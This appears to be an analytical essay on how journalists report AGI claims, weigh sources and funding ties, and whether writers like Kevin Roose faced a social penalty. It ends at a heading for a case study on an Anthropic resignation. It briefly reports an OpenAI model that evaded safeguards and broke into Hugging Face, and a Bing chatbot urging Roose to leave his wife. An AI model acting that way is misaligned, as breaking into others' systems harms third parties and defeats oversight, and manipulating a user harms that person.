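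Nearly all the usual reasons for discounting AGI can be used either to deny that AI has certain abilities or to doubt its timing and effects. For example, AI companies have missed their dates before, so a columnist can reasonably write that they will probably miss the next one. But a columnist who infers from those missed dates that models can't really reason has to explain the proofs of 2026. Similarly, it was accurate to report in 2025 that most experts thought scaling wouldn't be enough, but the survey behind that claim did not find that experts agreed AGI was decades away.

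The evidence from mathematics doesn't settle the dispute about speed, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try many approaches and learn which ones work. Most intellectual work can't be checked this way. No program can determine whether a legal strategy was wise or a newspaper investigation was fair. Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If that gap lasts, AI could outdo every mathematician and still be years away from replacing an editor. If it closes, doubters will have much less to say about AI's ability, and the argument will be almost entirely about how fast institutions can change.

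Williams admits that he has no decisive argument against imminent superintelligence and knows of no one who does, so he thinks societies should prepare for the possibility that it could arrive soon. The same reasoning applies to news. Editors send reporters to cover hurricanes that will probably miss the coast, and a newsroom that thinks superintelligence is unlikely this decade could still assign someone to investigate how likely it is.

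## How reporters decide whom to believe about AI

A reporter assigned to find out how fast AI is improving soon has to write about claims that can't be checked before the deadline. Suppose a company announces that its new model can do a programmer's job. The model isn't public yet, so the reporter can't try it. The company offers a video and half an hour with its chief executive. Some of the professors who could judge the claim take money from AI companies, and others have spent years attacking them. Rival sites have already run the story, and the editor wants it by the afternoon. The reporter mostly has to decide whose statements to print and how much doubt to express about them.

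### What a reporter can check before the deadline

Some claims about AI are easier to check than they look. In *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, a 2024 report for the American public radio program *On the Media*, Loewinger goes through several that reporters repeated without checking. One came from Cognition, a startup that had raised about $21 million and was promoting Devin, an "AI software engineer". The public had little to go on except videos of Devin at work, but WIRED and Bloomberg covered it as if it did what the company claimed. Carl Brown, a programmer with 35 years' experience, then repeated a task from one of the videos in 36 minutes. Timestamps in the video showed that Devin had taken more than six hours, and Brown noticed that it was fixing its own errors. He could discover this without access to Devin because he had the video and knew how to program.

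In April 2023 the CBS program *60 Minutes* told viewers that a Google model had learned Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's public documents, which CBS could have checked, listed Bengali text in the training data.

A television report that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, was harder to check. Julia Angwin, the founder of the news organization Proof News, told Loewinger that OpenAI had compared the model with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it before. An MIT researcher ranked it at the 48th percentile among people who had passed. Leaving out everyone who failed lowers the model's rank, so the figure for a typical candidate is probably somewhere in between. A reporter could have asked on the first day which test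 takers the model was being compared with, but the researcher's answer came out a year later.

Some other claims are impossible for a reporter to check. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and reported its accuracy as 0.76 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. A 2021 study of nearly 30,000 hospital patients found an accuracy of 0.63, according to CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI*. The researchers needed access to patient records to measure this.

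Reporters could correct their early judgments by returning to a story once better evidence exists, but they seldom do. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, complains in *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, a July 2026 article in Straight Arrow, that "what is missing is follow-up reporting". By the time anyone can tell whether a product worked, there is another one to cover, and editors dislike a story that is even a day late. Charlie Warzel, who writes about technology for *The Atlantic*, adds that journalists swarm to the same story because they see everyone in their social media feeds discussing an announcement and conclude that the whole world is. This is close to the herding that Scharfstein and Stein modeled, except that the reporters Warzel describes follow the crowd because it distorts their sense of what matters,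 even if they aren't afraid of being wrong alone.

### Whom the reporter can call

Company executives are easy to quote and know things about unreleased models that outsiders can't, but they also have a product to sell. In a 2023 reporting guide summarized by Princeton CITP, Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, said that reporters "tend to just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said". Reporters also relied on companies' accounts before chatbots. Sam Harnett, a former technology reporter for the San Francisco station KQED, wrote a 2020 paper on press coverage of companies such as Uber and Lyft, including some of his own stories. He found that reporters adopted the companies' vocabulary (such as "rideshare" for a paid ride), reviewed the services in the first person, and interviewed founders as heroes overcoming obstacles, including laws. News outlets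 repeated Uber's claim that its New York drivers earned $90,000 a year. The Federal Trade Commission later found that Uber had exaggerated drivers' earnings, and Uber paid nearly $20 million to settle.

An executive's statement is more credible when it contains a number or date that someone can check later, and even more so when the executive would get into trouble for making it up. Anthropic's figure for how much of its code Claude writes appeared in a securities filing, where a false statement can have legal consequences. That makes it more credible than a chief executive's vision of the future in an interview, which carries no such risk.

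Staff researchers are closer to the work and can usually explain how they got a result, though many own shares and need permission to talk. Former employees can speak more freely. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI might kill everyone, the investor David Sacks asked on the podcast *All-In* what evidence Coxon had brought forward that people didn't already have. Sacks isn't neutral, but his question is a sensible one to ask any former employee. Someone who saw a company ignore a failed safety test can describe it firsthand. If they left because superintelligence seems close, they are making a forecast, which may be good but depends much less on having worked there. Former employees' knowledge of the models also goes out of date within months.

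Academics are supposed to offer an independent view, although the ones reporters quote most have tended to have ties to industry. Few of them can test an unreleased model. They are most useful when they can judge a result without testing the model, as when a mathematician checks an AI-generated proof. Cutts (2026) similarly advises science reporters in *AI is Changing Science* that knowing their beat well helps them tell a noteworthy use of AI from hype. A reporter who has covered protein research for ten years already knows several biologists who can say whether a result matters.

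Independent evaluators, who test models on behalf of the public or the companies, seem like useful sources for reporters because they sometimes see models before release, but the companies choose them. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. The companies and evaluators were discussing having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

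The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but one person who knew about past dealings told Reuters that the information a company wants to protect can be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risks. This leads to arguments and redactions. A reporter quoting an evaluation should therefore ask who picked the evaluator and what the company had removed. Readers of the Reuters story have a smaller version of the same problem, because they have to rely on Reuters' judgment of its anonymous sources.

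Critics of the AI industry vary in how well they support their criticism. Brown, who says he regularly uses AI programming tools and thinks they are "cool", objected to a particular claim and showed what was wrong with it. Other critics in the same broadcast made weaker arguments. Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, approvingly quoted the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's description of chatbots as "autocomplete on steroids". Angwin praised a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI scientist, that AI would take years to become as smart as a cat. LeCun was an odd authority to cite in a program about reporters who trust the industry too much. His remark was also a forecast, and reporters have no more reason to accept a pessimistic forecast from an AI company's scientist than an optimistic one.

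### What access costs

AI companies decide which reporters get interviews, early access to models and returned phone calls. A reporter who asks difficult questions may get less of each, and technology executives now have plenty of other places to talk. *Autonomous agents*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in December 2026, describes a group of podcasts made by and for people in the industry. Four venture capitalists host *All-In*. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has committed billions of dollars to AI startups, produces its own show. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI bought another show, *TBPN*, for more than $100 million.

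These shows reduce reporters' bargaining power but are also useful to them. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, asks technical questions that a general interviewer wouldn't think of, and the answers are on the record. The 2023 forecast that Marcus later accused Amodei of abandoning came from Patel's podcast. A newspaper reporter who regards such shows as propaganda will miss much of what executives have committed themselves to.

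Companies sometimes volunteer bad news, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. People usually have good reason to believe an admission that hurts whoever makes it, and this one led to calls for investigations and legal action. Vinsel's point about criti-hype weakens that reason a little, because a model that can break into another company's systems is also an impressive product. But reporters did not have to choose between OpenAI and its critics, because Hugging Face could describe what had happened to it.

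### The 2022 list of pitfalls

The best-known advice for AI reporters is *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) compiled after reviewing more than 50 articles from *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. They published it two months before ChatGPT came out.

| Kind of error | The pitfalls | An example |
|---|---|---|
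| Flawed comparisons with people | Attributing agency to AI; pictures of humanoid robots; comparisons with human intelligence; comparisons with human skills | CNN put a robot on a story about software that finds patterns in financial data |
| Exaggerated, false or untestable claims | Hyperbole; loose comparisons with events like the industrial revolution; unjustified predictions; false claims about what a tool does; misreported studies; grand words for ordinary actions | The *Times* wrote that a grading program "teaches itself how to score", when it compared answers with an answer key |
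| Trusting interested parties | Treating company staff as neutral; repeating publicity language | The *Financial Times* told a story about exam software almost entirely from the seller's perspective |
| Neglecting limitations | Leaving them out; playing them down; casting those who raise them as "skeptics"; overlooking human labor; unexplained performance figures; calling AI an inscrutable black box | Bloomberg reported "90% accuracy" for a crime-prediction program without explaining the figure |

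In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 19 problems in one *Times* feature about Bakpax, a company that sold a grading program and closed in May 2022. Almost everyone quoted in the feature spoke for the company. To show what machine learning could do for students, the feature cited a study that never mentioned machine learning. In 2019, CNN reported that AI might diagnose disease as well as specialists do, based on a review which found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. CNN quoted an expert who called that finding the real story, but only at the end of the article.

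The advice about sources and numbers is still sound. The mistakes about Bengali and the bar exam came after the list, and a reporter who used it would probably have caught them. Teachers have adopted the list too, and *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for journalism courses, reprints it in full.

The advice about comparing AI with people is out of date. The first pitfall is describing AI tools as acting without human supervision "or implying that they may soon be able to do so", but companies now sell agents that work unsupervised for hours. The fourth is comparing AI's skills with people's, on the grounds that AI tools "only work in a narrow range of settings", which was true of Bakpax but isn't true of a general-purpose chatbot. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of an unjustified prediction is a sentence from a 2021 *Times* article, which said that clumsy chatbots would "eventually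 become truly conversational". Their complaint that the reporter gave no evidence was fair, but a reader who dismissed the prediction as hype would have been badly wrong, because ChatGPT appeared 21 months after the article.

The list's larger weakness is that all eighteen pitfalls concern making AI sound too capable, too mysterious or too good. None covers the opposite mistakes, such as treating a test of last year's model as conclusive evidence of what this year's can do, or assuming that a company that exaggerated its progress made none. That focus made sense in 2022 because coverage had been so favorable and industry-led. But a reporter who still relies on the list alone will get better at spotting false claims without getting better at recognizing true ones. Kapoor and Narayanan have themselves moved beyond that focus, as their 2026 essay with Bommasani shows.

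### Leaving out the future

Other guidance for reporters also focuses on what already exists. Garance Burke, who wrote the Associated Press's guidance on covering AI, told the Reuters Institute that journalists should ask whether a system works, where people use it, who makes money from it and which communities it might harm. These are good questions about a grading program or a sepsis alarm, but they are hard to ask about a model that doesn't exist yet. Warzel told Straight Arrow that a healthy press should concentrate on what is possible now and leave hypotheticals alone. Angwin, who had urged readers of *The New York Times* to distrust AI hype, said more bluntly, "I don't think our role is to call the future."

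A reporter who follows this professional rule could privately expect AGI in two years and never write about it. The rule alone could therefore produce much the same coverage as ridicule or disbelief.

The rule works well when a company answers criticism by promising that the next version will be better, which is how Angwin summarizes a WIRED reporter's rebuttal to the *Times* article. Brown was right about what Devin could do in 2024, but people who expected AI to take over a great deal of programming were right about the next two years. A reporter who considered only what AI could do at the time would have missed that change.

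Newspapers don't apply the rule consistently, either. They report forecasts of inflation, elections and the weather, often along with how well the forecaster has done before. AI reporters could do the same, since some AI forecasters now have records long enough to examine. Reporters could also test AI themselves. Axios (2024) asked Jack Clark, a former Bloomberg reporter who became head of policy at Anthropic, what he would write if he still covered AI. One of his ideas was to find the "craziest stuff" he could do with AI that any consumer could buy. A reporter who tried this with every new model could soon judge how fast AI was improving without relying on other people's claims.

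### Money on every side

Clark also told Axios that the press was doing a pretty good job on AI. He knows reporting from both sides, but he is also an executive at a company that reporters cover. Journalists and their employers have financial ties too, which give them conflicting incentives.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price* describes lawsuits and payments involving AI companies and news organizations in October 2026 alone. USA Today Co. sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, seeking more than $250 million. A group of Canadian news organizations sued Anthropic. Google extended a program that pays publishers for content, signing deals with more than 400 publications. The OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, 29 of them journalistic organizations. A publisher may sue one AI company, license its articles to a second and take a grant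 from a third. Some have sued a company that had previously given them money.

It isn't obvious how such ties would affect a story about AGI. A publisher suing AI companies might like to see them embarrassed, but it also wants a court to believe that they built something valuable out of its articles. News organizations also have a simpler grievance, which is that fewer readers click through to their sites because Google's AI summaries answer readers' questions. At the end of the *On the Media* report, Loewinger offers this as another reason for journalists to stop promoting the industry. It also gives journalists a motive to treat the industry unfairly, and readers have as much reason to consider that motive as they do an executive's shares.

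Within about a week in the autumn of 2026, two organizations with opposite reputations each promised $10 million for journalism. OpenAI pledged its money, half in cash and half in credit for its own products, to a fellowship program run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, reports that this doubled OpenAI's support. A newsroom that accepts the credit would be using products it may have to investigate. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Tani (2026) describes in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* as close to the AI safety movement, made the other pledge. Its first grant under the pledge was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.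 A second NPR project received $250,000.

Tarbell is best known for placing reporters in newsrooms. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page describes three months of training followed by nine months at an outlet, and past hosts include CBS News, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review*. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC News after a Tarbell fellow there wrote a story that mentioned the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about the dangers of AI. OpenAI objected that Tarbell had paid the reporter and that the institute was one of Tarbell's funders, but it did not dispute the reporting. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

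The institute provides little of Tarbell's funding. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page lists about $26 million in grants since 2022, and the institute gave $150,000 of that, or 0.6%. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave 89%. It is also the main funder of Transformer, the Tarbell newsletter that complained about the left's neglect of AI. So if donors' opinions do influence Tarbell's work, Coefficient Giving's matter far more than those of the institute, the donor OpenAI complained about.

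Tarbell responds that donors have no say over what reporters write. Its director, Cillian Crosson, told the Washington Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms have "complete autonomy" (*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*). Tarbell says it picks fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, regardless of their views. Transformer makes a similar promise about its own funders on its *Editorial standards and ethics* page.

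These rules address the crudest kind of influence, in which a donor kills or orders a story, but they do less about a donor's influence over which subjects get covered. Tarbell's *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts* invites proposals on present and future harms from frontier models and on AI companies' inner workings and lobbying. Even if every resulting story were accurate and independent, readers would see more stories about those subjects than they would have without the money. Whether this distorts the news depends on what editors would otherwise have neglected, and Tarbell argues that in-depth investigations were disappearing.

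The same applies to funders with other priorities. The Pulitzer Center, which gives reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate AI, accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting "inevitability and extinction narratives". In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the center announced nine reporters who would look into data centers, surveillance and governments' use of AI. A reporter with a good idea for a story about AGI would do better to apply to Tarbell than to the Pulitzer Center, which would be the better choice for a story about surveillance. Both reporters could do honest work, but an editor who can't afford to pay for either story will tend to run whichever one already has funding.

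## Reporters' accounts of a penalty for taking AGI seriously

Between December 2024 and the spring of 2025, five journalists writing for American outlets urged their colleagues and readers to take advanced AI more seriously. One of them, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, said he faced a "social penalty" for taking it seriously himself. Their accounts are the most direct evidence on whether treating AGI as a real prospect hurts a journalist's standing. But most of the five already had large audiences, and only two described anything like a penalty.

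### Five appeals

In *The media reckons with AGI*, Shakeel Hashim wrote in December 2024 that most journalists react to AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff", and that many call it a marketing stunt or a science-fiction fantasy. Hashim edited Transformer and ran the Tarbell Center's grants program, so he had probably discussed AGI with more reporters than almost anyone. He also had an interest in finding the subject neglected, since in the same article he asks newsrooms to spend more on it and mentions Tarbell's grants.

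He compares the scoffing to early coverage of climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made warming was real and imminent, and journalists then spent decades giving both sides a hearing even though scientists largely agreed. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, in Hallin's terms, reporters kept climate change in the sphere of legitimate controversy when it belonged in the sphere of consensus, whereas Hashim complains that they put AGI in the sphere of deviance. The both-sides coverage he regrets on climate would have been an improvement for AGI. It was also roughly what the evidence warranted in 2024, because AI researchers disagreed about AGI far more than climate scientists disagreed about warming.

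Hashim is more convincing about the companies' motives. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had told the Senate that AI companies regarded AGI as "an entirely serious goal". A reporter could doubt that they would reach it, but anyone who called it a stunt was making a claim about what the engineers believed, and could have checked it by asking some of them.

Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, wrote his appeal, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, the same month, after a conference on AI in Berkeley. It divides critics into two camps. People outside the industry tend to think that AI "is fake and sucks", while those who work on it or study it closely tend to think it is "real and dangerous". Newton accuses the outsiders of staring at "the floor of AI's current abilities" while engineers raise the ceiling. His main example is Gary Marcus, who had published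 questions that OpenAI's older models got wrong but GPT-4 got all right. Marcus replied that newer models often learn the exact examples he publishes and still get slight variations wrong.

Newton doesn't say he has been penalized for his views, but he does say that when he asked his readers how to cover AI, they told him to avoid predictions. A newsletter writer has good reason to listen to readers, so this advice discourages him from writing about AGI. But it applies to every forecast, including forecasts that AI will fail, and Julia Angwin and Charlie Warzel recommend the same rule to reporters.

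In March 2025 the *Times* columnist Ezra Klein published an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Klein's sources expected AGI within two or three years, according to CJR, and he urged anyone who doubted this to reconsider. Joshua Rothman then asked in *The New Yorker* whether people were taking AI seriously enough. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, he included himself in the criticism, saying that as "a humanist who works in media" he needed to think harder about what AI should and shouldn't do. Rothman agreed with the host, David Remnick, that people don't speak up because the technology makes them feel helpless, which would keep them quiet even if they had no fear of ridicule.

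Roose used the phrase "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously" in a tweet about Klein's piece, shortly before publishing his own column, *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready* (Roose, 2025). In the column, he predicted that a company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that people would then argue about definitions. Something close to this happened when Jensen Huang made his declarations in 2026. The phrase in the tweet doesn't specify the penalty. Later in 2025, the writer Jasmine Sun, who was helping Roose with a book about AGI, joked that he now spent his days trying to convert people and getting "yelled at on Bluesky". "I'm invincible now," he replied. The penalty seems to have been largely strangers being rude to him on social media.

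### Who the skeptics were

Within days, Max Read answered Roose's tweet in a newsletter essay, *The A.I. backlash backlash*, in which he asked whom all these appeals were aimed at. Newton named Marcus, then conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". The forecaster Nate Silver, who had accused left-wing intellectuals of "smug dismissiveness" that January, seemed to be answering two tweets. Klein named nobody. Read concluded that they were responding more to a dismissive mood on social media than to serious critics of AI.

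He expanded on the point in his CJR interview a month later. He said that the best-known technology columnists at the biggest American papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics", and that the *Times* had done a great deal to drive the latest wave of excitement. But strangers probably told Roose that AI was a scam whenever he posted about it, so Roose could easily imagine he faced a hostile consensus.

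This is a good explanation, because a writer hears only from the readers who reply. If a columnist has a million readers and one in a thousand sends an insult, the columnist gets a thousand insults, which would feel like contempt from the whole audience.

Read also conceded that after the first excitement over ChatGPT faded, people who admitted using AI or encouraged others to use it, especially in creative fields, faced intense criticism. He often found the wholesale dismissiveness on Bluesky annoying himself. Because Read is a skeptic, his account is better evidence of a social penalty than a complaint from someone who says they faced it. But he describes a penalty for using AI, not for expecting AGI.

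His question about who the skeptics are also has a partial answer. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, a reply to Newton, calls AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream" of technology executives, which is almost exactly what Hashim says journalists told him. Such skeptics did exist, then, though this one wrote an independent newsletter and did not edit a national newspaper. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Willison, 2024) describes another reply to Newton, by the writer Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine kinds of skeptic. Riley lists Simon Willison, a programmer, among the technical skeptics, who try to understand what AI can do and enjoy finding its flaws.

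Some of the replies were ordinary disagreement of a kind that doesn't damage anyone's standing. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, thought Klein was too certain that AGI was imminent, but called him "usually fabulous" and agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came.

### The ridicule of Kevin Roose

*Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose*, an essay on the American sports and culture site Defector, goes beyond ordinary disagreement. It calls Roose a "world-historic stooge and imbecile" and says his critics regard his work as "a disgrace to journalism and human dignity". The essay responds to a post in which Roose said that nobody could be a serious critic of AI while denying how useful it is. The writer took this as an attempt to make every critic look like a crank. That objection is fair, because defining who counts as a "serious critic" is a way of excluding people from the debate,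 but the essay then does the same to Roose far more harshly.

The essay's writer also argues that the obvious motives for promoting AI, such as attention, web traffic, access to executives and perhaps a job with one of them, are not enough, because most people would be too embarrassed to act on them. The writer proposes that Roose sincerely thinks life consists of picking winners. On this theory, he is betting on the rich and powerful men behind AI and expects their victory to make his critics' objections irrelevant.

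The essay offers little evidence about what Roose believes, and its theory would fit anyone whose views moved closer to those of powerful people. The theory also fits his record badly in one respect. *We need to talk about how good A.I. is getting* (Roose, 2022) urged *Times* readers to take AI's potential and risks seriously three months before ChatGPT came out. If he was picking a winner, he did so before most of the public had heard of it.

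An earlier piece, Defector's *Only Kevin Roose’s Editors Despise Him More Than I Do*, attacks Roose for writing that AI systems were growing more "intelligent". Roose's article was about whether AI might one day be conscious and deserve moral consideration. The Defector writer thinks companies encourage such questions as marketing.

These essays show that a writer can attract public contempt for taking advanced AI seriously, but they don't isolate AGI as the cause. The longer essay discusses at length Roose's earlier enthusiasm for cryptocurrency and his 2023 conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged him to leave his wife. A reporter without that history might have attracted much less scorn for the same column about AGI.

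The essays also suggest that journalists who take AGI seriously risk their reputations less by sounding afraid than by sounding bought or fooled. Roose isn't especially frightened of AI. He told Sun that he put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and considered himself an optimist, at least by local standards. His critics call him a "stooge", meaning someone who does the industry's publicity for it. The word "stunt" in Hashim's account reflects the same suspicion, as does Read's complaint that talk of AGI does Sam Altman a favor.

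Others have had similar treatment. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer describes the political writer Yascha Mounk as a normally level-headed man who has "had his brain broken by AI hype", and attributes Mounk's views to an emotional hunger for deliverance. The National Education Policy Center's *AI, Facing the Dark, and Human Sparknotes*, a repost from an education blog, mocks a conversation in the *Times* between Roose and Newton about using AI for tasks such as working out the settings on a toaster oven, so writers can apparently draw ridicule without predicting AGI.

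### Colleagues, editors and employers

Insults from strangers matter less to most careers than the opinions of colleagues and editors. The main evidence about colleagues is Hashim's account of journalists rolling their eyes and scoffing at AGI. He doesn't say how many journalists he had in mind or whether any of them treated a colleague who took AGI seriously worse afterward. People can scoff at an idea and still respect the person who raised it.

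Editors, by contrast, seem to have supported such coverage. The *Times* published Roose's appeals in 2022 and 2025, and Klein's interview, although by 2025 it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Roose told Sun that he had been playing with the Bing chatbot late one night and sent his editors the transcript because he thought they would enjoy it. By morning he had a dozen messages from people at the paper, who insisted on publishing it. He wrote the accompanying column in 45 minutes, and the *Times* printed the whole conversation.

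The editors' excitement doesn't mean they would have welcomed a sober article about AGI from a junior reporter, because a chatbot that tries to break up a marriage is an easy story to sell. Roose also described abandoning columns when an "internal critic voice" tells him that *Times* readers won't care. But his example was a column about the future of Google search, and he feared boring people.

None of the five describes losing work. Roose has since left the *Times*, but his website gives no sign that his views on AGI forced him out. By November 2026 he was a contributing writer at *The Atlantic* and co-host, with Newton, of *Machine Gods*, the NPR podcast that Tarbell helps to fund. His book, *The AGI Chronicles*, was a bestseller based on more than 150 interviews with people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His website lists his 2025 column among his selected work, which suggests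 he doesn't think it damaged him.

### Rewards, and the costs that skeptics report

Roose has clearly had two of the rewards that Defector lists, attention and access, but there is no evidence that he wanted a job at an AI company. He had told Sun that writing a book gets an author onto podcasts and speaking tours and "stamps you as a journalist of a certain seriousness", and his own book brought him benefits of this kind. He may owe much of this success to telling good stories about an important subject. Even so, he has a bestseller and a national podcast, so any penalty can't have been very large.

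Mockery can even help reporters, since critics who make fun of Roose's articles on Bluesky also pass them on to people who will read them, as Defector's writer points out. Being early can also be satisfying. Roose told Sun that AI researchers find it affirming to have staked part of their identity on a once-fringe belief that is now closer to the mainstream. By February 2026, an opinion columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was telling readers to learn about AI agents and recommending Roose as a guide to AI and jobs, beside a link to another piece calling for an anti-AI party. The columnist took AI's abilities seriously because of its alarming effects on workers.

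Skeptics say they are penalized too. Disconnect's reply to Newton says that critics of technology get called Luddites and excluded from the conversation until the harm is obvious, and that some suffer "severe career consequences", though it doesn't name anyone who has. It quotes Newton asking in 2021 whether crypto's skeptics had just reached the age at which they never wanted to understand a new technology again. Newton later said he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about crypto, since the skeptics had been right. He kept his newsletter and his podcast, which suggests that a well-known technology writer's career can fairly easily survive taking a technology too seriously.

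Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, says he writes what he believes "often at great personal cost". In the same reply he complains that Newton left out his six books and his Senate testimony, so he too has evidently benefited as well as suffered.

| | People who take AGI seriously | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Mockery | Well documented: Defector on Roose, deBoer on Mounk | Documented: Newton on crypto's critics |
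| Colleagues' disapproval | Hashim describes it in general terms | Disconnect describes exclusion in general terms |
| Editors' reluctance | No case reported; the *Times* published several appeals | No case reported |
| Lost work | No case reported | Disconnect mentions it but names nobody |
| Rewards | Large audiences, access to AI companies, a bestseller, grants | Books, Senate testimony, newsletter readers |

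Journalists who take AGI seriously and those who are skeptical can both show that people have been rude to them, and both groups have prominent members who are doing well. Each also says the other has the comfortable position. Newton says skepticism is comforting and fun, while Disconnect says enthusiasm is what gets a technology journalist ahead. Both could be right, but about different places. Someone on Bluesky in 2025 might have lost friends by predicting AGI, but in San Francisco a few months earlier, Roose had been asked at two parties in one month whether he was "feeling the AGI".

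### The White House briefing and other evidence from outside newsrooms

A March 2023 White House press briefing looks less dismissive of AI risk in The American Presidency Project's transcript than in the accounts of people who worry about AI, who sometimes say the room laughed at the idea of human extinction. Peter Doocy of Fox News said that a thousand of the world's smartest people had warned of profound risks from AI, and asked whether the administration would regulate it. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, gave a routine answer about the administration's plans, and the transcript records no laughter.

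Doocy then quoted an expert from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that without an indefinite pause in AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" People laughed, including Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. Doocy went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She repeated that the government had a process in place, and soon afterward said, "We are taking this very seriously."

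In this transcript, the laughter comes after Doocy's deadpan question, so people may have been laughing at his joke rather than at the warning. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* also records laughter right after the quotation, which would mean some people found the prediction itself funny. In both versions, she went on to answer him.

The coverage was more dismissive than the briefing. Mediaite treated the exchange as comedy about a "robot apocalypse". *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023), a report for *The Independent*, put her laughter first in its headline, though the article included her answers. Doocy seems to have lost nothing, and Mediaite credited him with getting laughs and a compliment. He had quoted an expert and made a joke of it, which let him ask about extinction in front of his colleagues without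 appearing to believe in it. The exchange concerned existential risk, so it is weak evidence of how people in the room would have received a claim that AGI was a few years away.

Looking odd may be riskier for politicians than for reporters, because politicians need votes. In a *Times* column, *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look*, Dowd (2025) quotes Nate Soares, the institute's president, who had just warned lawmakers on Capitol Hill about superintelligence. Soares said that sympathetic lawmakers wouldn't speak publicly because they worried "that it looks a little too crazy" or that they would sound like doomsayers. If he is right, and if those lawmakers misjudged their colleagues' views, this may be a case of pluralistic ignorance.

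But Soares was reporting other people's reasons, and a politician might say the same thing to end a meeting politely. Dowd gives another reason for their silence, which is that the industry had more than $200 million to spend against politicians who stood in its way. A lawmaker might well find it easier to admit embarrassment than fear of donors. The column is a small piece of evidence that a prominent journalist could sound alarmed in 2025. Dowd wrote in her own voice that "an Armageddon is coming", the *Times* published the column, and at least one local paper reprinted it.

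Machine-learning researchers have another reason to be careful, because colleagues can take a warning about AGI as an attack on their field. Ordinary listeners can be blunter. In a San Francisco café, Sun once asked a firm believer in AGI to make the case for it. After the believer left, a woman at the next table who had overheard asked what on earth they had been talking about and said, "He was crazy!" Politicians and strangers in cafés seem to worry about madness, while Roose's critics in the press accuse him of servility.

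### The people who didn't write a column

All these accounts come from people who chose to speak. Journalists who expected AGI and met no hostility had little reason to write about it, so the accounts probably make hostility look more common than it was. But they also leave out journalists who were ridiculed into silence, which makes it look less common, and nobody knows which group is larger.

The speakers are also unusually secure. Klein and Roose had columns at *The New York Times*, Rothman was a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, and Newton owned his publication, so they could all keep working even if colleagues thought less of them. A freelancer who pitches a story about AGI and gets no reply loses work without learning why, and a staff reporter who decides not to suggest one leaves no record. Any serious penalty would fall mainly on people like these, and they are missing from the evidence.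 The only employee in a well-documented dispute of this kind is Jacob Coxon, who faced attacks from critics after resigning from Anthropic, but Coxon wasn't a journalist.

These accounts also lack a comparison group. Columnists who write about vaccines, Israel or school closures get abuse online too, and probably some disapproval at work. To find out whether AGI attracts more abuse than other subjects, researchers could compare the replies to Roose's AGI columns with the replies to his other columns and to equally prominent skeptics. Testing for lost work would be harder, but researchers could send editors matched pitches from invented freelancers, some proposing to investigate whether AGI is near and others an equally ambitious story about AI and jobs, and compare how many replies each kind gets.

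## A case in detail: the Anthropic resignation of September 2026

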